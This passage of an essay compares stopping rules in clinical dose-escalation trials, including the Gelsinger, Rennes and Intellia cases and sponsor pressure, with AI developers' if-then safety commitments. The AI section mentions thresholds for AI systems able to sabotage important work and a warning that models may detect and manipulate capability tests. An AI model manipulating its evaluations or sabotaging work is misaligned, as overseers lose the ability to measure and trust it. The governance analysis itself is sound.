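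Wilson directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. In his reply to the FDA, he described himself as the trial's sponsor, responsible for overseeing compliance with the protocol, and said he had delegated much of the recruitment and care of patients. The FDA answered that he was also the investigator, since he had signed the official investigator's statement and attended the meetings where the team discussed prospective patients. An investigator normally reports toxicities to a separate sponsor, who can question a decision to continue, but Wilson held both positions.

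Wilson also had a financial interest in gene therapy. He had founded Genovo, a biotechnology company that helped fund his institute, and both he and the university held shares in it. The FDA did not allege a financial motive, and a researcher with no shares could have made the same decisions out of confidence in the treatment. When the agency sent the 2002 letter, it was seeking to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs but had not made a final decision.

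### What a looser rule would have done

The stopping rule was clear, and the main failure was that the people responsible for applying it did not do so. The investigators continued without permission, and the FDA had already shown that it would make exceptions. Incomplete information was also a problem, but mostly for the ethics boards, since the FDA eventually had the data from the fourth cohort.

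More clinical judgment would probably not have helped, because the team was already using it to explain toxicities one patient at a time. An explanation that is plausible for one patient is much less plausible when every patient in the cohort has the same reaction, as with the rising creatinine described earlier.

A team that strictly followed the much looser 3+3 would have stopped at the fourth dose. Two of the four cases would have been enough to end escalation, even if the medical histories had ruled out the other two. A team using BOIN with a 30 percent target would have permanently excluded the dose after four DLTs in four patients. Under either design, Gelsinger could not have received the sixth dose. The trial's own rule was stricter than the 3+3 but protected him less, because its exceptions were negotiable.

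Physicians who wanted to be more cautious also had evidence from monkeys, which a count of human toxicities would not include. In October 1998 the researchers gave the virus to a monkey, which developed a dangerous clotting disorder within two days. Two other monkeys developed severe forms of the disorder after receiving related viruses, and the researchers had to kill them. The researchers infused another person three weeks after the first monkey's treatment, and one more about four months later, without adding the risk to the consent form.

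Continuing the trial also harmed the field. According to Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026), Gelsinger's death discouraged gene therapy research for nearly a decade.

### The stopping rules for BIA 10-2474

In the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, the investigators gave healthy volunteers another dose the morning after one of them went to the hospital, without breaking any stopping rule. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down a natural cannabis-like substance in the body. Its Portuguese developer, BIAL, sponsored the trial, and the French contract research organization Biotrial ran it. On January 6, 2016, eight volunteers began a planned ten days of daily dosing, six on 50 milligrams of the drug and two on a placebo.

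*Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and colleagues, compares the approved protocol with what happened in the trial. The protocol offered its stopping rules only as a guideline. It said the team should not raise the dose further if four or more people in a cohort had severe drug-related events of the same kind. Significant changes in laboratory results, vital signs or ECGs were also grounds for stopping, but only if they affected at least six people, which was everyone in a cohort who took the drug.

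These thresholds were very high for healthy people. If each person had a 50 percent chance of the same severe reaction to a dose, at least four of six would have it only 34 percent of the time. The team could therefore have escalated past that dose about two times in three without violating the guideline. Under the 3+3, a design for cancer patients, the chance of escalating past such a dose is 17 percent.

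The French social affairs inspectorate's report, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation d'un essai clinique* (D'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), found two more gaps in the protocol. The protocol set a threshold for severe events but none for serious ones, such as hospitalization, although protocols for similar drugs had addressed serious events. It also covered only dose increases and did not specify when to stop giving the drug to people already in a cohort. The investigator and the sponsor could halt a cohort at any time but were not required to.

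### The morning of January 11

One of the volunteers became ill on January 10, his fifth day on the drug, and went to the hospital that evening. Bird and colleagues report that a second volunteer also had symptoms that day. Even two cases fell well short of four, and reaching four would only have prevented an increase in dose. No stopping rule had therefore been met. The inspectors' report sets out what happened next:

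| Time | At the hospital | At Biotrial |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 8:23 p.m. | | The on-call investigator requests the transfer |
| 8:40 p.m. | | The investigator tells the doctor who will give the next morning's dose |
| 9:28 p.m. | Staff register the volunteer | |
| Monday, 5:12 a.m. | He scores 14 out of 15 on a scale of consciousness | |
| 7:30 a.m. | Staff call the neurology resident back | |
| 7:55 a.m. | | The night doctor hands over and mentions having refused to take the volunteer back overnight |
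| From 8:00 a.m. | | Staff give the other seven volunteers their sixth dose |
| About 9:00 a.m. | | A doctor calls the hospital for news |
| 9:56 a.m. | His score has fallen to 8 | |

Nobody appears to have deliberately decided to continue. A doctor gave the sixth dose because it was on the schedule. Biotrial staff told the inspectors that they had expected the volunteer to return and that the hospital hadn't called them. One answer, in translation, was "Nobody asked the question." Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation.

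Biotrial argued that no specific rule required it to seek news of the volunteer, and that French law obliged the hospital's doctors to keep the investigator informed. It also said that nobody had established the cause of his illness by 8 a.m. D'Autume and Duhamel rejected this defense. They accepted that the protocol complied with regulations, but held that an investigator's duty to protect participants included finding out how the sick volunteer was. They noted that Biotrial had raised a possible link with the drug when it sent him to the hospital.

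BIAL and Biotrial agreed to suspend dosing that afternoon. By then the first volunteer was in a coma and, according to Bird and colleagues, two others had symptoms. The first volunteer died on January 17. Four of the other five who had taken the drug became ill, and the fifth went to the hospital as a precaution.

Both the rule and the decision-makers failed in this trial. The protocol didn't cover the situation, and no one used the freedom it gave them to be cautious. They could have obtained the missing information with a phone call. The decision-makers eventually used their judgment to stop the trial when no rule required it, but only after another dose had been given.

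A simple stopping rule would probably have prevented that dose. Under the EMA's current guideline, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly related to the drug, and the volunteer's transfer on Sunday night would have met that condition. Dosing would then have stopped until someone had reviewed the case, rather than continuing unless someone intervened.

It is less clear how much harm the rule would have prevented. The man who died had taken only five doses, and the other five volunteers on the drug had also taken five by Sunday evening. Some of them might have become ill even without a sixth. Still, waiting would only have delayed a dose of a drug that offered these healthy people no medical benefit.

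### Intellia's pause in October 2025

Intellia Therapeutics, an American gene-editing company, had a written rule that stopped dosing in two large phase III trials of nex-z, a single infusion that disables a gene in the liver. The trials were testing it for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart or nerves. They did not involve dose escalation, so the only decision was whether to treat more people.

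Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced on October 27 that it had paused dosing and screening in both trials of nex-z. A patient treated on September 30 had developed a grade 4 rise in liver enzymes together with raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver may be failing. The company learned of this on October 24 and said the case met the protocol's criteria for a pause. More than 450 people had already received nex-z.

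The FDA placed both trials on a formal hold on October 29. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) later reported that the patient had died on November 5 and that the treating physician had described other illnesses that complicated the case. Grade 4 rises in liver enzymes had occurred in fewer than 1 percent of patients in the heart trial and in none in the nerve trial. The company ordered more frequent blood tests after dosing at every site. In late January, Carey (2026) reported in *Intellia's nex-z moves ahead, but only for ATTR-PN for now* that the treatment could proceed only for the form of the disease that affects the nerves.

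This account comes mainly from the company, but if it is accurate, the rule, the information and the decision-makers all worked. The pause didn't require anyone to establish the cause of the liver injury first. The patient's other illnesses could have been a reason to continue, as medical histories were in Pennsylvania. Instead, people could investigate those illnesses while no new patients were receiving the drug.

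A committee without a written rule might also have paused, since liver failure is alarming and the FDA acted within days. But it would have had a reasonable argument for continuing. If this was the only such case among 450 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from less than 0.01 percent to about 1.2 percent, and some physicians would accept a risk in the lower part of that range for patients with a serious disease. Because the rule was written in advance, nobody had to debate this while a company's main product was at stake.

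The pause couldn't protect people who had already received the infusion, because a one-time treatment can't be discontinued after it is given. The useful response for them was closer monitoring. A stopping rule for such a treatment protects only people who have not yet received it, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

### Stopping before a rule requires it

Two companies stopped trials of CAR-T therapies for autoimmune diseases in the summer of 2026, apparently by choice in at least some cases. CAR-T therapies use immune cells engineered to attack particular targets. Wu (2026) reported in *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns* that side effects had led Novartis to halt development of its therapy, rap-cel, for several diseases. Bristol Myers Squibb voluntarily paused its program for a similar therapy, zola-cel.

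Pharmaphorum's *Novartis halts CAR-T trials after patient deaths* (2026) reports that Novartis stopped eight trials after three deaths. If each death occurred in only one trial, at least five trials had none. A rule that counted only the harm within each trial would probably have let those trials continue. Someone at Novartis had to consider the trials together, unless the protocols already required a halt after a death in another trial.

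A sponsor is better placed than a site investigator to make this kind of decision because it sees results from every trial of its drug. The need to consider evidence from outside the trial is one of the better arguments for judgment, but a written rule can cover some of that evidence. For example, the protocol for each trial of a therapy could require a pause after a possibly related death in any of them.

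The Bristol Myers pause is harder to classify. Pharmaphorum describes it as a precaution, which suggests that the company acted before it had to. But in October, *BMS reveals death from septic pneumonia of multiple sclerosis patient in CAR T trial* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed a death in its own phase I trial of zola-cel. If the patient died before the pause, the company may have been responding to that death, and perhaps to a condition in the protocol. A sponsor can call a pause "voluntary" when no regulator ordered it, even if the sponsor's own protocol required it.

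## Which approach resists sponsor pressure better?

A sponsor that wants to continue a trial can do so in several ways, most of which don't look like misconduct. Suppose a small company is testing its only drug in a 3+3 trial, and two of the six patients at the fourth dose have had DLTs. Under the protocol, the team must stop escalating. The company's managers believe the drug needs a higher dose to work, and the company will run out of money within a year.

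### Seven ways to keep a trial going

The company could have prepared for this result by writing a more lenient rule at the start. Now it could amend the rule, get one of the DLTs relabeled, replace one of the two patients, leave an event out of the committee's data, persuade the committee to continue, or break the rule. Nobody appears to have measured how easy these moves are, so the ratings below are based on how each approach works. The column for caution-only discretion assumes that a toxicity count or a printed table sets the upper limit.

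| Sponsor's move | Fixed counts | Models | Judgment alone | Upper limit with caution-only discretion | Record left, and who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a lenient rule | Possible, but fairly visible | Easy to hide in the prior | Unnecessary | Possible, but the committee can hold the dose | Protocol; regulator and ethics committee |
| Amend the rule | Slow | Slow | Unnecessary | Slow | Amendment; regulator and ethics committee |
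| Relabel an event | Easy | Easy | Often unnecessary | Easy, but the committee can hold the dose | Only if someone keeps the first label; treating physician |
| Replace a patient | Easy if the protocol allows it | Easy if the protocol allows it | Less useful, since physicians may remember the patient | Easy, but the committee can hold the dose | Enrollment records; treating physician |
| Filter the data | Easy | Easy | Easy, unless the deciders treated the patients | Easy, unless the deciders treated the patients | Hospital records; inspector |
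| Persuade the decider | Little to gain | Little to gain, unless the team may override | Easy | Can remove caution but not raise the limit | Often none; other members |
| Break the rule | Obvious | Visible to someone who reruns the model | No rule to break | Obvious | Dosing records; anyone with the protocol |

A sponsor's safest move is to write a lenient rule, because then nobody has to break it later. The 3+3 has fixed thresholds, so a sponsor can make it more lenient only through the definition of a DLT or the observation window. Suppose a dose causes DLTs in 40 percent of patients, but half of those DLTs appear after the first month. A 3+3 team has a 31 percent chance of escalating past that dose if the window is long enough to catch them all, but a one-month window lowers the recorded rate to 20 percent and raises the chance to 71 percent. An ethics committee can at least see the length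 of the window and ask for a longer one.

A sponsor can hide leniency much more easily in a model. In the earlier worked example of the CRM, three toxicity curves were equally likely at the start. After two DLTs in three patients at the third dose, the next cohort would receive the same dose, or the second dose if the team also used a 25 percent overdose limit. Now suppose the statistician gives the most pessimistic curve a starting probability of 15 percent instead of 33 and divides the rest equally between the other two. With the same results, the estimated DLT risk is 24 percent at the third dose and 34 percent at the fourth. The recommended dose is then the fourth, which is closest to the 30 percent target, even though two of three patients had DLTs at the third. The overdose limit doesn't prevent this, because the estimated probability of an overdose at the fourth dose is only 21 percent.

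Few members of an ethics committee would object to a starting probability of 15 percent, but almost all would object to a table of dose transition pathways in which two DLTs in three patients lead to a higher dose. A rule against escalating straight after a DLT would also prevent that increase. A committee that approves a model should therefore ask for both the table and the rule.

A prespecified stopping rule is harder to change than an investigator's judgment because amending it requires approval, which takes time. This requirement protects rules based on toxicity counts and rules based on statistical models equally well, but only if the team submits the change for approval, which the leader of Jesse Gelsinger's trial failed to do.

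Sponsors can change the DLT count without changing the rule by relabeling an event, replacing a patient or filtering the data, so neither a 3+3 nor a model offers much protection. In the company's trial, any of the three could turn two DLTs in six patients into one in six, which would permit escalation. The MHRA also warns that a protocol's terms for replacing people who withdraw may inadvertently shrink the cohort, which can weaken the decision. A committee that can only be more cautious than the rule can still hold the dose after a doubtful relabeling, but only if its members know about the event. It is not clear that sponsors relabel events often. In the comparison by the contract research organization Rho, sponsors attributed serious events to the treatment more often than investigators did.

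The four approaches differ most in how easily a sponsor can sway the decision. Under a 3+3, the sponsor has nobody to persuade once the DLT count is settled. If physicians decide by judgment alone, the sponsor can argue that the patients have no other treatment left, or that the DLTs were unusual, and the minutes may show only that everyone agreed. With caution-only discretion, the sponsor can talk the committee out of its caution but cannot get a dose above the limit.

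Sponsors have a much harder time persuading a committee when each member has a veto than when a majority decides. If each of five members independently has a 50 percent chance of giving way to the sponsor, a majority gives way half the time, but all five give way only about 3 percent of the time.

### Why a sponsor would abandon its own plan

The company in the example wrote its own stopping rule, presumably in good faith. Economists have a theory of why people abandon such plans. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best available policy at every moment than by following a fixed rule, even if it is well informed and wants only the public good.

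One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. It could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and if people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses are standing, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. A law against building on the flood plain would prevent both.

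The general argument has two periods. People make a choice x₁ in the first period, based partly on the policy π₂ that they expect in the second. The best plan takes account of two effects of π₂:

total effect of π₂ = its effect in period 2 + (its effect on x₁ × the effect of x₁ on welfare)

When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, so a government choosing the best policy then considers only the first term. The two plans agree only if people's earlier choices did not depend on the expected policy or did not affect welfare.

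Before a dose-escalation trial starts, the sponsor needs the ethics committee to approve it, physicians to refer patients and patients to enroll. They all rely partly on the sponsor's promise to stop if the drug proves too toxic. By the time six people have taken the fourth dose level, the sponsor already has the approval and the patients, so the promise now only restricts it. But ethics committees that expected sponsors to break such promises would insist on lower doses or reject the trial. A sponsor can therefore benefit from a stopping rule that it cannot easily escape.

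This is only an analogy, because the theory depends on people anticipating what the decision-maker will do, and someone with advanced cancer is unlikely to know how a company behaved in its earlier trials. The sponsor also has a simpler reason to break its promise than the government in the theory does. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that an incentive to mislead is unsurprising when the two sides want different things. The theory is more useful for what it implies about which kind of rule works.

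### Visible and costly to break

Kydland and Prescott concluded that rules should preferably be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also preferred rules that change slowly except in an emergency, and suggested that new rules for taxes and the money supply might take effect only after two years. Many dose-escalation trials are shorter than that, but the approval process for amendments has a similar purpose.

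Simplicity can conflict with accuracy. Stokey discusses a central bank that can control inflation by fixing the exchange rate, which the public sees directly, or by controlling the growth of the money supply, which the public has to infer from inflation. If inflation jumps under the second policy, outsiders cannot tell whether the bank cheated or was unlucky, so an honest bank sometimes loses its reputation by accident. Stokey reports a result by the economists Atkeson and Kehoe that a bank that can bind itself should choose whichever method controls inflation more precisely, but one that cannot should prefer the exchange rate even if it is somewhat less precise.

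The 3+3 resembles the exchange rate in this model, and the CRM resembles the money supply. A trial may as well use the CRM, the more accurate design, if a regulator can rerun it and enforce the result. If participants have to rely on what outsiders can see, the 3+3 is worth some loss of accuracy. BOIN avoids most of this trade-off because it was about as accurate as the CRM in simulations and its decision rules fit on a card. But no design lets an outsider see whether the team classified each event correctly.

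A visible breach also has to cost the sponsor something. Roughly, a sponsor that thinks only of money will break a rule if

gain from continuing > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

If stopping would cost a company $50 million and getting caught breaking the rule would cost it $200 million, the rule deters the company only if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. Basing the rule on a simple count raises that chance. But a company that will go bankrupt if it stops has little left to lose, so even a large penalty may not deter it. In that case, the protocol needs someone outside the company, such as the investigator or the hospital pharmacy, who can physically withhold the next dose.

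It is not always clear who could hold a sponsor accountable for breaking a stopping rule. In Relias Media's *Duke*, Kevin Schulman, a Duke professor who led a study of research contracts, argues that only the sponsor's contract with the institution, not the protocol, legally binds the sponsor. This seems too strong, since regulators also hold sponsors to their protocols, but it is a good reason for a hospital to put the stopping rule in the contract as well.

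*Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials* (Rochon, Sekeres and colleagues, 2011) provides some evidence that outside enforcement works. The study surveyed investigators at Canadian sites about practices meant to keep research independent. Institutions generally required contract reviews, and 88 percent of investigators with contracts for industry-funded trials said these always happened, compared with 73 percent for other trials. Journals recommended that funders not control the final study design, but not all required it. Only 17 percent of investigators in industry-funded trials said their funders never had that control, compared with 57 percent in other trials. Enforcement may not explain the whole difference between the two practices, because a company cares much more about the design of its trial than about who reads the contract.

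### Managers who overruled a hiring test

A sponsor's persuasion would be less worrying if people who override a formula usually had good reasons. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this question at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. They counted an exception when, for example, a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one.

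Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers and found that when a manager's rate of exceptions to the hiring test was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed in the job for 6 to 7 percent less time. This suggests that managers weren't making exceptions because they knew something the test missed, since those who made more would then have hired better workers. Some applicants were passed over for someone with a red score but hired in a later month. Those with green scores stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and those with yellow scores about 12 percent longer. The managers don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, since exceptions did not raise output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

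The study was not an experiment, and it had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which a green applicant turned the job down. The result did hold in groups with plenty of green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' private knowledge may be more valuable in skilled work. No sponsor was pressing these managers to make exceptions. The test's designers had also fitted it to the later performance of many workers, while a dose rule may be based on six patients and some guesswork.

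The findings therefore provide little evidence about whether physicians choose doses well, but they do count against assuming that an override reflects special knowledge. In the study, an exception always meant choosing someone with a lower test rating. The nearest equivalent in a trial is giving a dose that is too risky according to the model, which caution-only discretion prohibits. A contract research organization with hundreds of trials could use the same method to check whether committees that override more often see more DLTs in the cohorts that follow.

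### Influence over investigators and committees

Most of the direct evidence about sponsors' influence comes from later-stage trials or from surveys that mix all stages. In the Canadian survey, 37 percent of 732 investigators had experienced or witnessed a financial conflict of interest. Of the 85 who had experienced one themselves, a third described problems with recruitment, such as pressure to enroll patients, and 72 percent said their experiences involved industry-funded trials. Pressure to enroll could discourage an investigator from pausing a trial, because a pause stops enrollment, but it is not the same as pressure to escalate.

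*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 industry-funded phase III and IV trials from leading medical journals. The funder had helped design 92 percent of them, and 83 percent of the lead academic authors had financial ties to the funder beyond the trial. Of 80 lead authors who answered a survey, only 29 said academics had the final say on the design. Yet most found the collaboration beneficial, and only nine reported a disagreement with the company. Requests to suppress findings also seem fairly uncommon. In a survey described in Science News' *Industry attempts to influence medical care*, 9 of about 230 industry-funded researchers said sponsors had asked them to withhold results, and 30 said sponsors had asked them to delay publication.

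These low numbers are only partly reassuring. They may mean that sponsors seldom ask for anything improper, but they may also mean that investigators with ties to a company see less to object to. *Discordant financial conflicts of interest disclosures* cites a study of 344 American oncologists who had co-written reports of pivotal cancer-drug trials. In that study, 76.5 percent had received at least one industry payment, and 32 percent had not fully disclosed their payments from the trial's sponsor.

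Phase I investigators can have an even more direct stake. In the breast-cancer trial reported in *A Phase 1 Proof of Concept Study*, seven authors held shares in the sponsor, EpiAxis Therapeutics, which also initiated the protocol, the data collection and the analysis. They disclosed this, and nothing suggests it affected a dose decision. But if such a team chose doses by judgment alone, an outsider would have to trust people who could gain from continuing.

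An independent monitoring committee protects against sponsor pressure less than its name suggests. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 charters, mostly from trials of treatments for infectious diseases and cancer. In all 13, the committee could only advise the sponsor or the trial's leaders. Only two charters, both from publicly sponsored trials, covered what would happen if the sponsor or leaders disagreed with the committee. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed members to disband but not to make their recommendations public. One commercial charter let the committee see only masked data, so its members could not tell which patients had received the drug.

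Thirteen charters are too few to show what is typical, and the researchers had trouble getting even those. They found three of the five commercial charters in lawsuit documents. The secrecy is also a problem because participants can't check whether a committee has the power to stop the trial.

Sponsors also influence who joins these committees. Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, interviewed 22 members, most of whom had joined through invitations or recommendations from colleagues. Some invitations came from researchers or sponsors the members had worked with before. One statistician thought an outside committee would add little to a small early trial, because the people running the trial could decide on escalation themselves. In an earlier survey by Tereskerz and colleagues, described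 in *Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations*, only 55 percent of members said their most recent board had rules on conflicts of interest.

Investigators may not be free to stop a trial even when it looks independent of its sponsor. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* covers 12 trials that seemed to have been run without sponsor involvement. In one of them, the protocol required the investigators to consult the sponsor before stopping early.

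Regulators expect sponsors to have someone apply the halting rules. In a letter to a Duke University physician sponsoring a study, FDA (2023) wrote that the sponsor had to ensure that a committee reviewed the safety data and made determinations about those rules. The agency had found that 22 of the 28 serious adverse events on the study's own list were missing from its annual reports. The list attributed 20 of the 22 to causes other than the study product. The FDA asked for an explanation and did not accuse anyone of hiding the events. The study's title is redacted, so it is unclear whether the study involved dose escalation. The letter leaves the sponsor in charge of setting up the committee that is supposed to check the sponsor.

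### A physician who can refuse

The case for judgment is strongest when the sponsor has written a lenient rule. Suppose the protocol has a one-month observation window, and a patient from the previous cohort develops heart failure in the seventh week. Because this happened after the window closed, the count of dose-limiting toxicities is still zero, and the team may escalate under the 3+3, BOIN or the CRM. An independent physician, who is legally responsible for the participants' care, can refuse to give the next dose.

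A weak rule can be worse than no rule because it gives the sponsor an excuse. After the death in Rennes, Biotrial defended itself by pointing to the lack of a specific rule. The French inspectors rejected this defense, but another authority might not. Without a rule to cite, the people in charge would have to explain why continuing was medically reasonable.

This argument depends on the physician being independent and able to stop the trial. Many investigators have ties to the sponsor, and in a large trial one physician's refusal may change little. According to *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China*, sponsors of multi-site trials allocate the places in each cohort or let hospitals fill them first come, first served. Because they need speed, sponsors have also chosen sites more for their ability to enroll patients than for their experience. A physician who refuses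 to give a higher dose may lose the place to another hospital.

A protocol can guard against sponsor pressure by giving every site investigator a veto over escalation for the whole trial. Investigators can then be more cautious than the rules require, which is the main benefit of judgment, but the sponsor can't talk them into exceeding the dose limit. One overcautious investigator can hold up a useful drug, so the protocol might let an outside panel overrule a veto, provided the dose stays within the limit.

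No study appears to have compared fixed counts, models, judgment and caution-only discretion under pressure from a sponsor. In principle, a simple upper limit with a veto for investigators blocks more of the seven moves than any other approach. It does little against a sponsor that controls which events reach the committee and how they are labeled. To prevent that, someone the sponsor cannot replace would have to compare the committee's data with the hospital records before each dose increase.

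## If-then commitments in AI developers' policies

Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards to a model, or to hold it back, if it reaches a stated capability. These promises have the same form as a stopping rule, but one company usually fills most of the roles that a trial divides among several parties. The company pays for the model, trains it, runs many of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to continue. The people at risk do not enroll or give consent, and many of them will never use the model.

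### The idea and its early adopters

Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, nobody outside the company will get access until safeguards reliably block such help.

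Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had made the case for if-then commitments at greater length that September in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is close, because someone who thinks a capability is decades away gives up little by promising to respond to it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have similar ones by a 2025 summit in France.

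The same feature is also a weakness, because a promise that is easy to make while the trigger seems remote may lose support once the trigger is near, as the theory of broken plans in the previous section would predict.

### Three policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in positions where they could sabotage important work, and for automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally.

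The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches a Critical capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

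Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews the case for a model's safety before releasing any model that has reached one of these levels. For levels that concern AI research, it also conducts this review before large-scale internal use.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
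|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | AI greatly speeds up AI research |
| Promised response | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, published reports | Safeguards before deployment, and during development at the Critical level | A safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
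| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group | Internal review bodies |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the company's trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

None of these three policies gives anyone outside the company a veto like the one regulators and ethics committees have over protocol amendments. Anthropic comes closest with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. The board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its consent.

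### A threshold that is hard to count

Anyone who knows the protocol can check whether two of six patients had DLTs. Few AI thresholds are as easy to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the High threshold for cyberattacks is vague and that it is unclear how much assurance is enough for safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly numerical. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The second condition applies only if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

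Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years multiply the gains:

9² = 81

If the pace rises by a factor of k, the gain in one year is 9ᵏ, which is 27-fold if k is 1.5 and 81-fold if k is 2.

Nobody can observe k directly. Researchers have to combine different measures of capability, estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and decide how much of the difference comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computers. This attribution is at least as hard as deciding whether a drug or a cancer damaged a patient's liver. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem that doesn't arise when assessing liver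 damage.

The evidence also arrives late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's filings from before it sold shares to the public. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

### Five judgments in four months

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and outside experts made a series of judgments about this one threshold:

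| Date | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in its Risk Report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| November 5 | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | The threshold had plausibly been crossed by July 15 |
| November 6 | Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing for herself | The threshold appears to have been crossed |
| November 9 | Anthropic, on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though that is uncertain |
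| November 10 | Anthropic, in a filing to investors | The threshold is met, based on what the company expects of future models |

METR had access to a private version of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But according to Zinner, METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold gain, a difference far too small to measure reliably. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

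Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that it had. She had not seen the unredacted report. Four days later Anthropic reached the same conclusion based on its forecasts and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in its current models.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different dates and some concern a single model while others concern a trend. Still, an outsider could not have predicted from the policy's text when Anthropic would declare the threshold met. In a dose-escalation trial, two physicians may disagree about whether a particular event is a DLT, but they normally agree on the definition of a DLT.

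Anthropic's decision to count expectations is cautious, and it makes sense when the measurements lag behind the research. A trial team does something similar when it holds a dose because drug levels are rising, before any participant has a dose-limiting toxicity. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not include the names of the future models or the amount of acceleration the company expects.

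### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic announced a complete rewrite (Anthropic, 2026) that dropped this unilateral commitment.

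The new policy contains narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
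| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue this strongly | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race if even one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to keep going is likely to be greatest. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four could. For a promise to delay to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all of them could, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

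It is also unclear whether the November announcement triggered these promises. They apply to a highly capable model, but Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expected overall progress and said that its newest released model did not meet it. A future model might count, since the promise for a company in the lead covers one that Anthropic "will imminently develop." The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for interpreting its terms.

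Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

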